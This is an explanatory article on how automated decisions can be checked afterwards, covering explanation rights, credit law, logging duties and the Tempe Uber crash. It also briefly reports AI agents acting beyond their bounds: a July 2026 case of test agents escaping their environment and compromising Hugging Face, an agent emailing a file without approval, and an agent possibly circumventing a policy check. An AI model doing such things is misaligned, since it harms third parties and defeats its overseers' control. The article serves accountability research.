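# Verifying automated decisions after the fact: investigation, independent audit and the power to halt

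## What it means to verify an automated decision

An automated decision is an output or action of a computer system that changes someone's position, whether or not a person approves it. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, public bodies to award benefits and housing, and employers to sift job applicants. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) includes cases where the machine only supplies information and an official then decides. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, is narrower, applying its stricter rules only to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The wider definition is better for checking decisions, because an official who approves whatever the system proposes may add no judgement of their own.

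People affected by an automated decision often cannot tell how it was made. Cobbe and colleagues mention an applicant in Australia who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and intellectual-property rights protected it. The applicant had to take the authority's word for the result. Verification, by contrast, means establishing a claim about a decision from evidence that does not rest only on the word of whoever made it.

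### Outcome, basis and permission

An outsider may want to establish three separate things: what the decision was, what it rested on, and whether the rules allowed it. A small example keeps them apart. A lender scores loan applicants with the formula

score = 500 + 3 × income (in thousands of euros) + 4 × years at current address − 20 × missed payments

and refuses anyone below 620. One applicant earns €40,000, has lived at the same address for three years and has missed one payment. The score is 500 + 120 + 12 − 20 = 612, and the lender refuses the loan.

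A letter states the outcome, but people read outcomes too broadly. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what the record of a decision must preserve, gives the example of a dataset label marked "accepted" that later readers take to mean "true". Similarly, the lender's refusal means only that a given formula produced a number under 620 on a given day. A second lender who reads it as "this person does not repay debts" is relying on a judgment that nobody made.

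The letter also does not establish the basis, meaning the inputs, rules and computation that produced the decision. An applicant with an income of 30, three years at the address and no missed payments scores 602 and gets the same letter. Keeping the inputs rules out some explanations, but not all. Suppose the lender raised its cut-off from 600 to 620 in the spring. A file that holds the three inputs and the word "refused" does not show which cut-off was in force, and 612 was a pass under the old one. According to *Record Sufficiency*, organisations tend to keep inputs and outcomes, but less often record which rule somebody applied, who applied it and within what limits.

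Now suppose the outsider has the inputs, the formula, the cut-off and the date. Running the sum again gives 612, which confirms the arithmetic but hardly shows whether the decision was permitted. The missed payment may belong to another customer with the same name, in which case the right score was 632 and the lender should have approved the loan. English administrative law, from which Cobbe and colleagues take their approach, forbids public decision-makers from relying on wrong facts, ignoring relevant information or considering irrelevant information. Recomputing a score detects none of these faults, because the same inputs give the same score whether or not they are true.

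The formula may also be the problem. It doesn't mention sex or ethnic origin, but it rewards years at one address, and some groups move house more often than others. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) describes how American and European law treat rules that are neutral on their face but unequal in effect. Under the US hiring guidelines it describes, a selection rate for a protected group below 80% of the other group's rate indicates discrimination. A firm that hires 50% of its male applicants and 20% of its female applicants has a ratio of 40%, well below that threshold. Computing the ratio requires the outcomes of everyone who applied, not just one applicant's file. An employer whose ratio is too low can still plead business necessity, a defence that, according to the paper, US courts received more favourably than the EU's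 Court of Justice.

Evidence can fully establish what a decision was based on without showing whether the decision was lawful. The evidence needed to show that may be outside the case file.

### When a language model or an agent decides

The lender's formula is unusually easy to verify because it fits on one line and anyone can repeat the calculation by hand. If a language model instead reads the applicant's documents and writes "refuse", the inputs and output are just as easy to store, but the model computes that output using billions of numerical parameters, none of which corresponds to "minus 20 for a missed payment". The software also usually draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so a second run on the same documents can produce a different decision. If someone asks the model why it refused the application, it generates more text, which may or may not name the factors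 that produced the refusal.

Cobbe and colleagues argue that a reviewer can often test whether a decision was lawful without understanding how the model works, by checking which factors the designers selected, what data they trained it on, what inputs it received for the decision, and which outputs an official relied on. This works well for the complaint about the wrong missed payment, but less well for a complaint that the model gave weight to something in the documents that it should have ignored.

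Even the outcome is hard to establish when the decision comes from an AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools to act. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, then drafts and sends an email. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The log shows the query and the email, but it may omit that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved the reworded second attempt. Without those steps, an investigator cannot tell whether the agent complied with the check or got around it.

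Responsibility is also spread across several steps. A user instructs an agent, the agent picks an add-on skill, the skill calls a tool, and the tool calls a service. A log of the last call alone does not lead back to the first instruction. Records can also leave out the options the system passed over. *Brain API* (2026) lists six questions an auditor might ask about a request to such a system, including what else the system considered and whether a policy-compliant option was available. Two of the six could be answered from an ordinary admission log. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival product and favours that product, but its point about alternatives is sound, because a record of one verdict on one proposal has no place for them.

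Nian and colleagues conclude from such gaps that checking an action against a policy has three possible results: the action complied, it violated the policy, or the record is insufficient to decide. This applies to formulas as well. If the policy depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, the result is "undecidable" no matter how many other events the log contains. Suppose the lender's own policy requires a loan officer to review every refusal within ten points of the cut-off. The applicant's 612 is eight points short, so the requirement applies. If the lender's system has no field for an officer's review, nobody can tell from its files, even if they are otherwise complete, whether the lender followed its policy.

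Conversely, an outsider can show that an action broke the rules without knowing its basis. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Under the firm's policy, an email with an attachment needs a prior grant, which is a permission that a signed-in person approved for that recipient and that file. On 6 March the agent emails an attachment to a press address, and the mail gateway records the delivery. The agent's own log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the server that issues grants has none covering the email, and its log for the period is complete. That one email contradicts the firm's claim for all of March, even though it remains unknown why the agent sent it and what the user thought the confirmation meant.

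Supporting the claim would have been much harder than refuting it, because it would have required evidence that the records captured every email of the month, and a matching grant for each one.

### Investigation, audit and halting

Three activities go under the heading of holding automated systems to account, and they differ in almost every respect.

| | Investigation | Audit | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
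| Question | What happened in this case, on what basis, and did the rules allow it? | Does this system or organisation meet stated criteria? | Should the system go on making decisions? |
| Object | One decision or event | A whole system or organisation, usually through samples or tests | Future operation |
| Who does it | A regulator, court, ombudsman or accident investigator; the operator's own staff | Internal auditors; an outside firm, researcher or public body | Whoever has both the means and the authority: operator, provider, regulator or court |
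| When | After the event | Before use, at intervals, or after complaints | At any time, including before anyone has findings |
| What it yields | Findings about that event, sometimes a remedy | A judgement against the criteria, as good as the sample allows | No further decisions, and no finding about earlier ones |

In the lender's case, an investigation would examine the one refusal and find out who missed the payment. An audit would sample perhaps a thousand applications and compare approval rates. A halt would suspend the scoring and send new applications to staff, but it would not change the applicant's refusal.

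The audit column specifies a "stated" standard because the choice of standard can change the result. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent, evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards fixed in advance. It cites the news organisation ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. According to Cobbe and colleagues, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program rated black people medium or high risk more than twice as often as white people. The developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both statements can be true of one system, but in practice no system can satisfy both standards of fairness at once, so an auditor who has not said which standard applies can report either result.

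Investigation, independent audit and the power to halt can each exist without the others. A lender may keep flawless files on a scoring service that runs on a supplier's machines and that nobody at the lender can suspend. An auditor may test a model on ten thousand made-up applications and pass it even though the operator stored nothing about its real ones, so no refused applicant can have a case reopened. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a case of halting without investigation from July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test escaped their closed environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Perez argues more broadly that stopping is a legal and institutional practice and not merely a switch, because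 somebody must have the authority and sufficient grounds to stop a system.

Published schemes divide these activities differently from the table, which causes a good deal of confusion. Cobbe and colleagues call their framework "reviewability" and split the life of a system into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. Audit is a step within investigation, alongside disclosure, and covers both routine in-house checks and an outside investigator's examination of a particular outcome. The framework has no separate step for stopping the system. Nian and colleagues use "auditing" to mean reconstructing what an agent did, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility, which is an investigation in the table's terms. Verma and colleagues treat reviewability as part of "auditability", which they distinguish from transparency (information about the system is available)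 and explainability (people can understand how it works). By their definition, auditors can assess an opaque model, provided they have the documentation, data trail and logs.

Schemes written for agents more often list halting separately. Risk guidance for agents now commonly treats auditability, the ability of authorised parties to reconstruct what an agent did, as one principle and interruptibility, the ability of people to pause, redirect or stop it, as another. In a 2026 article whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, the legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan proposes six layers, modelled on the rules for aircraft, ships, drones and other vehicles: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, lifecycle traceability and suspension. Three of the six cover checking, tracing and stopping, and together the layers are meant to ensure that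 there is a human or a firm whom the law can hold liable.

The differences are partly a matter of wording, but they affect anyone who buys or regulates these systems. A seller who calls a product "auditable" may mean that it writes logs or that outside auditors are allowed to test it, and neither implies that anyone can turn it off.

### Who is who in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, assigns duties by role. The provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in the course of its work. In ordinary usage the deployer is the operator, but the Act uses "operator" as a collective term for providers, deployers, importers and others in the supply chain. A lender that buys its scoring software is a deployer and the software company is the provider, but a lender that builds its own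 model is both. Notified bodies, independent organisations designated by member states, assess certain high-risk systems, including some biometric systems, before they reach the market.

The heaviest duties are for high-risk systems, and include automatic logging and a means for a person to interrupt the system. These duties were postponed in 2026 and do not apply yet. Zhao gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Assessing the creditworthiness of individuals is an Annex III use, so the December 2027 date applies to the lender if the Act covers its system. A formula whose weights people set entirely by hand may not count as an AI system, but a model that learned its weights from past loans very probably does.

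### Five views of what makes verification possible

Some people want the person affected to be given reasons, arguing that she knows her own circumstances and has the strongest motive to find a mistake. Advocates of record-keeping put more trust in records the system made at the time, because investigators can test them against other evidence, whereas a reason composed afterwards may be only a plausible story. Some cryptographers want the operator to prove mathematically that it applied a rule fixed in advance, in a form that outsiders can check without seeing the rule or anyone's data. Supporters of independent audit want an assessor with no stake in the answer to examine many decisions together, since unequal treatment of a group appears only across many cases. Others put the power to halt first, arguing that somebody must be able to stop the system from making the next decision, whatever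 anyone learns about past ones.

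## The case for giving reasons to the person affected

A lender that tells each refused applicant what counted against them gets every refusal checked by someone who knows the facts, for the cost of a letter. The applicant who scored 612 can tell at once whether she missed a payment. An auditor who samples the lender's files would not notice a missed payment entered against the wrong customer, because the entry looks the same as a correct one. The applicant also wants the loan, so she will spend an evening looking for the bank statement, which a regulator with thousands of complaints will not do over a single refusal.

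Without reasons, a right to object is of little use. Someone refused a loan can write back that the refusal is unfair, but she doesn't know whether to enclose payslips, a tenancy agreement or a bank statement. The Australian applicant for a rental subsidy was in this position. Giving reasons also constrains the lender. If it cites a missed payment in March, it will have trouble defending the same refusal in June on grounds of income.

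The case for giving reasons predates machine learning. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments to that US law, which gives examples of reasons that would help a refused applicant, such as short residence in the area, a recent change of job or too much existing debt. An applicant can use any of these without understanding scoring, because she only needs to know enough about her own case to notice a mistake.

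### Rights to an explanation in EU law

The GDPR has stricter rules for decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to these decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An operator that relies on contract or consent must still let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards.

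Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can request "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Neither article uses the word "explanation", which appears in recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble. Lawyers disagreed about how much the operative text required. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* (Douglas, 2025) describes a continuing debate over what kind of explanation EU law demands and what purpose it should serve.

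Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from deployers of high-risk systems. As Douglas quotes it, the deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure, and of the main elements of the decision. That wording also suits decisions in which an official approves what the system proposes. The GDPR's stricter rules often do not cover such decisions.

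### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The leading case on the GDPR right is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a phone contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had.

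The agency had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this fell short of Article 15(1)(h). Its decision became final, but the agency supplied nothing further. When CK applied to have the decision enforced, the City Council of Vienna refused, saying the agency had already done enough. She then sued in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what information the agency had to give her.

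At a minimum, the expert wanted the personal data used, the formula, the value each factor took in CK's case, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had computed under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answers. By then the Vienna court had clear indications that the agency's information was wrong. That information showed that CK had very good credit standing, but the profiling actually used had marked her as unable to afford €10 a month. The court asked the CJEU whether people have a right to information detailed enough for them to verify it.

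While the case was pending, the CJEU (2023) held in a dispute over the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it. This closed off an easy way for the agency and the phone company to avoid the GDPR by claiming that one had only supplied a number and the other had only read it.

In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The court reasoned that the information is meant to help people give their view on a decision and contest it, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The controller (the organisation responsible for the processing) must therefore explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, however complex the computation is.

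A controller does not meet this duty by handing over "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm", or a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. This counts against part of the expert's list. A controller can still disclose a formula alongside an explanation, and the lender's one-line sum with a sentence of commentary might well be clear enough. But a list of a model's ten thousand weights would explain nothing to an applicant. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could instead accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

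The judgment also dealt with the contradiction between the good score and the refusal. If the agency had withheld the profile it actually sent to the phone company, CK could obtain that profile under her right of access to her data. If the result sent to the company differed from the good score, the agency had to explain how it reached that result.

The CJEU held that a controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had as a rule denied access wherever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that EU law rules this out, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot decide the outcome in advance.

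The Court gave CK less than the Vienna court had asked about. She is entitled to a true explanation, but the judgment does not require the agency to give her the means to prove it true, such as the year's worth of other people's scores. Where secrecy is in dispute, that material goes to a judge or an official, who may or may not pass it on. According to the CJEU's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court does not decide the dispute itself, so the case went back to Vienna more than five years after CK had won her first judgment. The Austrian authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), moved faster, sending a circular in March 2025 to the trade body for financial service providers to alert its members to the right of access in credit scoring.

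### Reasons after a credit refusal in the United States

US credit law requires less explanation than the CJEU does, but requires it sooner and without the applicant having to ask for the "logic". Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or notice of the right to receive them. Citing the lender's internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach the qualifying score does not meet this requirement.

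The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer credit, explains the requirements for a lender's reasons in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, even if the applicant cannot see how a factor, such as the age of her car, relates to repaying a loan. The lender need not describe how or why a factor hurt her, so it may write "length of residence" instead of the clearer "too short a period of residence". The commentary requires no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help.

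Every factor in a score contributes something, so the lender has to decide which ones are "principal". The commentary describes two acceptable methods and allows any other that gives substantially similar results to either. A lender may compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed, or it may compare her with all applicants. The largest shortfalls become the reasons. Here is how the 612 would come out under each, with invented averages:

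| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 120 | 126 | 6 | 132 | 12 |
| Years at address | 12 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| Missed payments | −20 | −20 | 0 | −4 | 16 |
| Total, with the starting 500 | 612 | 622 | 10 | 648 | 36 |

A rejected applicant's main problem is her income when she is compared with people who just passed. Her missed payment is then left out of the reasons, because those people had, on average, missed one too. When she is compared with everyone, the missed payment is listed first. If that payment belongs to another customer with the same name, the choice of comparison may determine whether she ever discovers the error.

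The commentary still stands, but the CFPB has withdrawn some of the guidance around it. Circular 2022-03, as the law firm Krieg DeVault summarises it, told lenders using complex algorithms, including machine learning, that they must still disclose specific principal reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists that circular, and Circular 2023-03 on the use of sample forms, among documents withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The notice of withdrawal, the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), covered 67 documents. Its general ground was a policy of not issuing guidance, and it did not dispute their contents. The duty to disclose reasons comes from the regulation, and the commentary makes no exception for complicated models.

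### Counterfactual explanations

The CJEU's suggestion about different data had a well-known precedent. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling people what would have had to be different to change the decision. Such a statement can be short and true without disclosing the model. They intended these statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or change their situation to get a better one next time.

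Finding a counterfactual is a search problem. Let x be the applicant's data, f(x) her score and y′ the score she needs. The search looks for altered data x′ that minimise

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term penalises altered data that miss the required score, and d measures how far the altered data are from her real data. Raising the weight λ forces the search to reach the required score, and the search then selects the altered data closest to her real data.

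In the lender's case, the search is simple enough to do by hand. The applicant is eight points short of the 620 needed to pass. Without the missed payment, she would score 632. She would score 620 with an income of about €42,670 instead of €40,000, or with five years at her address instead of three. Many combinations would also work, such as an income of €41,000 and a little over four years at her address, so there are many true statements about what would have reversed the same refusal.

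The distance d ranks these changes, and someone has to define it. Euros, years and missed payments have no common unit, so Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the typical spread of that variable in the data. Suppose the spread is €8,000 for income, four years for residence and one missed payment. The changes then measure 0.33, 0.5 and 1, and the explanation cites her income, the smallest change. If the lender instead takes the spread from a narrower group of customers, whose incomes differ by only €4,000, the change in income rises to 0.67 and the explanation cites her address. Neither explanation mentions the missed payment, although removing it would help her score the most.

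The three purposes also call for different explanations. The income figure is useful to someone who plans to apply again next year, provided the lender hasn't changed the cut-off by then. It is useless to someone whose file contains another customer's missed payment. She needs to know about the payment so that she can dispute it. If the missed payment were her own, knowing about it would be little help with a future application, since she couldn't undo it.

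### When giver and receiver have opposed interests

A lender has a motive for giving one true reason rather than another. Applicants don't dispute the income they declared themselves, but citing a missed payment can lead to a complaint, a search through old records and perhaps a reversal. A lender that wants its refusals to go uncontested will therefore cite income.

Bordt and colleagues base their objection on this conflict in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). They assume a provider that wants an accurate classifier and explanations that neither the person affected nor an examiner can contest. The algorithm uses a coarse and incomplete description of the world, which limits what any explanation can mention. Even within those limits, they argue, there is no uniquely correct explanation to hold the provider to, so the provider can find an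 incontestable one even without tuning its system to fool a particular explanation method.

The lender's formula supports their point, although it is far simpler than the systems they discuss. Shapley values, a widely used method, assign each input a share of the gap between one person's score and an average score. For a formula that only adds and subtracts, these shares equal the shortfalls in the table above. The ranking of reasons therefore changes with the choice of average, so anyone who can choose the average can determine which reason comes first.

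Douglas adds that for complex models these methods only approximate what the model did, with no guarantee of accuracy. He concludes that only models simple enough to interpret directly should make fully automated decisions. That would remove the approximation, but the lender's formula is already as interpretable as a model can be, and its decisions still have several true explanations.

Defenders of giving reasons can answer that even a bad reason gives the applicant something to challenge. In the Austrian case, CK never saw the formula, but she had a document that described her as a good credit risk, although she had been refused as a bad one. This conflict gave the Vienna court grounds to doubt the agency's account. Without any explanation, she would have had much less to challenge. A false reason also puts the operator in breach of the law, since the CJEU requires the principles "actually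 applied" and the CFPB requires factors "actually" scored.

This answer works best against careless operators. The agency's information plainly contradicted the outcome. A more careful company would have sent something consistent, which the applicant could not have told apart from the truth (whether an expert could is a separate question). The answer also doesn't help against a true reason chosen to discourage a challenge, because the reason contains nothing false to expose.

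The GDPR already contains a better remedy for explanations that are true but selective. The CJEU noted that the right to check the accuracy of one's data comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), not from the right to an explanation. The applicant can therefore ask for her file whatever the letter mentions, and the file will show one missed payment, so the lender's choice of reason matters much less. This works very well with three inputs, but with several hundred, many of them derived from other data, she would need the explanation to know where to look, and the lender's choice would matter again.

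### Patterns across many people

Some faults do not show in the reasons given to any one person, even when those reasons are honest. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the lender, and 250 of them belong to an ethnic minority whose members move house often. The lender refuses 100 of the 250 and 150 of the other 750. The approval rates are 60% and 80%, a ratio of 75%, which would fall below the 80% threshold in the US hiring guidelines. Every refused applicant may receive a letter that correctly gives "length of residence" as the reason. None of the letters reveals the ratio, and an applicant's right of access to their own data does not extend to the other 999 files.

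The letters are still of some use in such a case. Kirat and colleagues explain that US courts require a worker who claims this kind of discrimination to identify the particular rule that causes it. A stack of letters that all cite residence would point to such a rule. The worker must also present compelling statistics, which the letters can't replace.

In US credit law, even good statistics on unequal effects may no longer support a claim. The CFPB amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) reports that, under the new rule, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover neutral practices with unequal effects. Opponents have challenged the rule in court. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, they did not ask for a preliminary injunction to suspend it, and the briefing will run into January 2027. A lender must still tell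 each refused applicant that length of residence counted against her, but in the regulator's view the Act gives her no claim over that factor's effect on her group.

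## The case for records that investigators can use

Advocates of record-keeping base their case on when the evidence is created. A bank writes a loan refusal letter after making the decision, so it can pick whichever true reason is least likely to cause trouble. The stated reason may also be mistaken or self-serving, and the applicant has little to test it against. The bank has much less choice when its software stores the score, because nobody yet knows that the refusal will lead to a complaint. An investigator who has the log, which the software writes automatically as it runs, can check the letter against it and check both against the bank's payment data.

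English courts already review officials' decisions largely in this way. Cobbe and colleagues explain that administrative law imposes no general duty to give reasons, and that judges mostly examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was right. They also object that explanations leave the person affected to understand and challenge a model she often could not avoid. With good records, a regulator or an ombudsman can do this for her.

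Some experimental evidence supports this view. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work through fourteen software tasks, then asked three language models what fault each agent had been dealing with. The models named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs when given the agent's log, but in at most 17% when given only the finished code. This comparison slightly overstates the value of the logs, because the models that received one also received the output of a failing test.

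### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. An experimental driving system fitted by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was controlling the car, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Uber gave it the data the car had recorded and, at the agency's request, a playback of the sensor readings. The investigators used these to build a timeline of how the software had classified the woman at each moment. In the timeline, "other" means an unknown object, and lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

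| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classified as | Predicted path | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (by radar) | None | Detected her for the first time |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (by lidar, as in all later rows) | Standing still | Treated her as a new object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still | No change of plan |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | No change of plan |
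| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other by turns | Standing still and left lane by turns | No change of plan for her |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | No change of plan |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No change of plan |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way | Planned to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Found steering no longer possible; held back braking for one second |
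| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | The employee took the wheel |

The car detected her in good time, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB also describes two design rules that explain the timeline. Under one, whenever an object's classification changed, the software ignored its earlier positions when predicting its path, so after each change it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as stationary. Under the other, if the new label was "vehicle" or "bicycle" and lasted for a moment, the software assumed that the object would continue along its lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

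The other rule covered emergencies, which Uber defined as situations requiring braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency the software first did nothing for one second, because Uber feared false alarms and expected the employee to step in. It then braked up to those limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. At 5 m/s³, brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It never planned to brake hard. It planned the gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, and the data do not show whether the slowdown began before the employee took the wheel.

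According to the log, the car slowed from 44.8 to 39 mph before it hit her because its route turned right at the next intersection. The software had planned the deceleration 3.6 seconds before impact. A record of speed alone would have been misleading, because the car would have seemed to be braking for a pedestrian. If the log had recorded only the first detection and the collision, investigators would have had to guess whether the sensors had failed, the software had misjudged her path or the brakes had not responded. The entries in between pointed to the software's handling of reclassified objects and its braking rule, and Uber later changed both.

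The log also let the NTSB check people's memories. The employee said that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's control tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data contained no input from her in the last 19 minutes. A camera inside the car had filmed her looking down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. Records that the police obtained from video-streaming companies showed her account playing a television show throughout the trip.

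Even this unusually full record left gaps. It contains the label "other" at 5.2 seconds, but not what in the laser data led to it. The NTSB traced the missing "pedestrian" label to the software's design, which made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Investigators needed interviews and company documents to learn that Uber had no dedicated safety manager and had cut the crew from two to one a few months earlier. Cobbe and colleagues expect similar gaps in other fields, and want organisations to record how they commissioned, bought and tested a system as well as what it did. They call the common case where nobody thought such things worth recording "unwitting opacity".

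Another weakness of the timeline is that its most important column, which shows how Uber's software classified the woman, came from Uber alone. Investigators compared Uber's figures for the car's movements with data from Volvo's own control modules, and the two agreed, but Volvo's modules held nothing about the classifications. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists three members of the group that worked on this part of the inquiry: an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and an adviser from Volvo. Uber itself reran the recorded sensor data through newer software and reported that the newer version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

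### What the AI Act requires

Uber recorded so much because its engineers used the recordings to develop the car. A lender or a benefits office has less reason to keep such detailed records, so the AI Act will make logging compulsory for high-risk systems.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. In the text adopted in 2024, these are events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to the provider's monitoring after the sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. The Act specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

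Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial-services law already requires.

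The Act lists the records that must be kept for biometrics, but it has no such list for credit scoring. It does not specify that the lender must record which cut-off was in force, or whether a loan officer reviewed an application that narrowly missed it. Zhao notes more generally that Article 12 requires recording without naming the records that would settle a given claim, or who should write them. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. In September 2026, a European standard on AI logging was awaiting approval, and an international one had reached its final draft.

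Six months is also short for a dispute. The Austrian credit case was still in the courts more than five years after CK won her first judgment. A company that deleted its logs as soon as the Act allows could lose the evidence before a court asked for it.

### Five conditions for an agent's record

Nian and colleagues try to define what a record of an AI agent must contain to support a defensible verdict on one of the agent's actions. Such a verdict has five parts, each of which depends on its own condition: what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence.

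*Action recoverability* means that the record includes the actions that matter, with enough detail to reconstruct them. A log may show that an agent queried a customer database but leave out the query and the answer. Nian and colleagues therefore measure both the share of actions that appear in the record and the share of the necessary fields that each entry preserves.

*Lifecycle coverage* concerns the stages around an action, such as blocked attempts, retries, approvals and handovers to another agent. It is hard to measure because a log with no approval can mean either that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval. Investigators cannot tell which happened unless the software also marks where each stage begins and ends.

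*Policy checkability* means that the record has the fields a rule refers to. Nian and colleagues limit this to rules a machine can apply, such as "this tool needs prior approval". They leave aside rules that depend on meaning, such as "disclose nothing that could identify the customer".

*Responsibility attribution* requires the whole chain from the user's instruction to the final effect. *Evidence integrity* is protection against later changes, graded in four levels: none, append-only (nobody can delete or reorder entries), hash-chained, and digitally signed.

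They support the framework with three sets of results. In the first, they scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. Almost two thirds involved tools that accepted unchecked input from the language model. They treat this as a sign that such projects are not ready for auditing, though the evidence is indirect, since a project can have insecure tools and an excellent log. Dai and colleagues looked directly at logging in sixteen agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept an append-only log that still required this trust.

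Nian and colleagues placed a checkpoint called Aegis between an agent and its tools. It examines each call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person, and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set the researchers had chosen and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, so an agent that makes a hundred calls would lose less than a second. This is good evidence that keeping better records need not slow an agent much. The records are weaker on responsibility, because they identify who made each call but not the full chain of instructions behind it.

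In the third set, they tried to work out which agent did what when the logs were gone. Their method hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that someone with the key can later tell which agent wrote each part of a finished text. With four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of the text correctly. In a harsher test, which stripped out all identifying information, the figure was 21% to 24%, against at most about 4% for other methods. Guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so if the measure is a simple hit rate, the method did about as well as chance in the harsher test.

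They developed all three tools themselves, and they have not yet fully audited any system that meets all five conditions.

### Hash-chained logs

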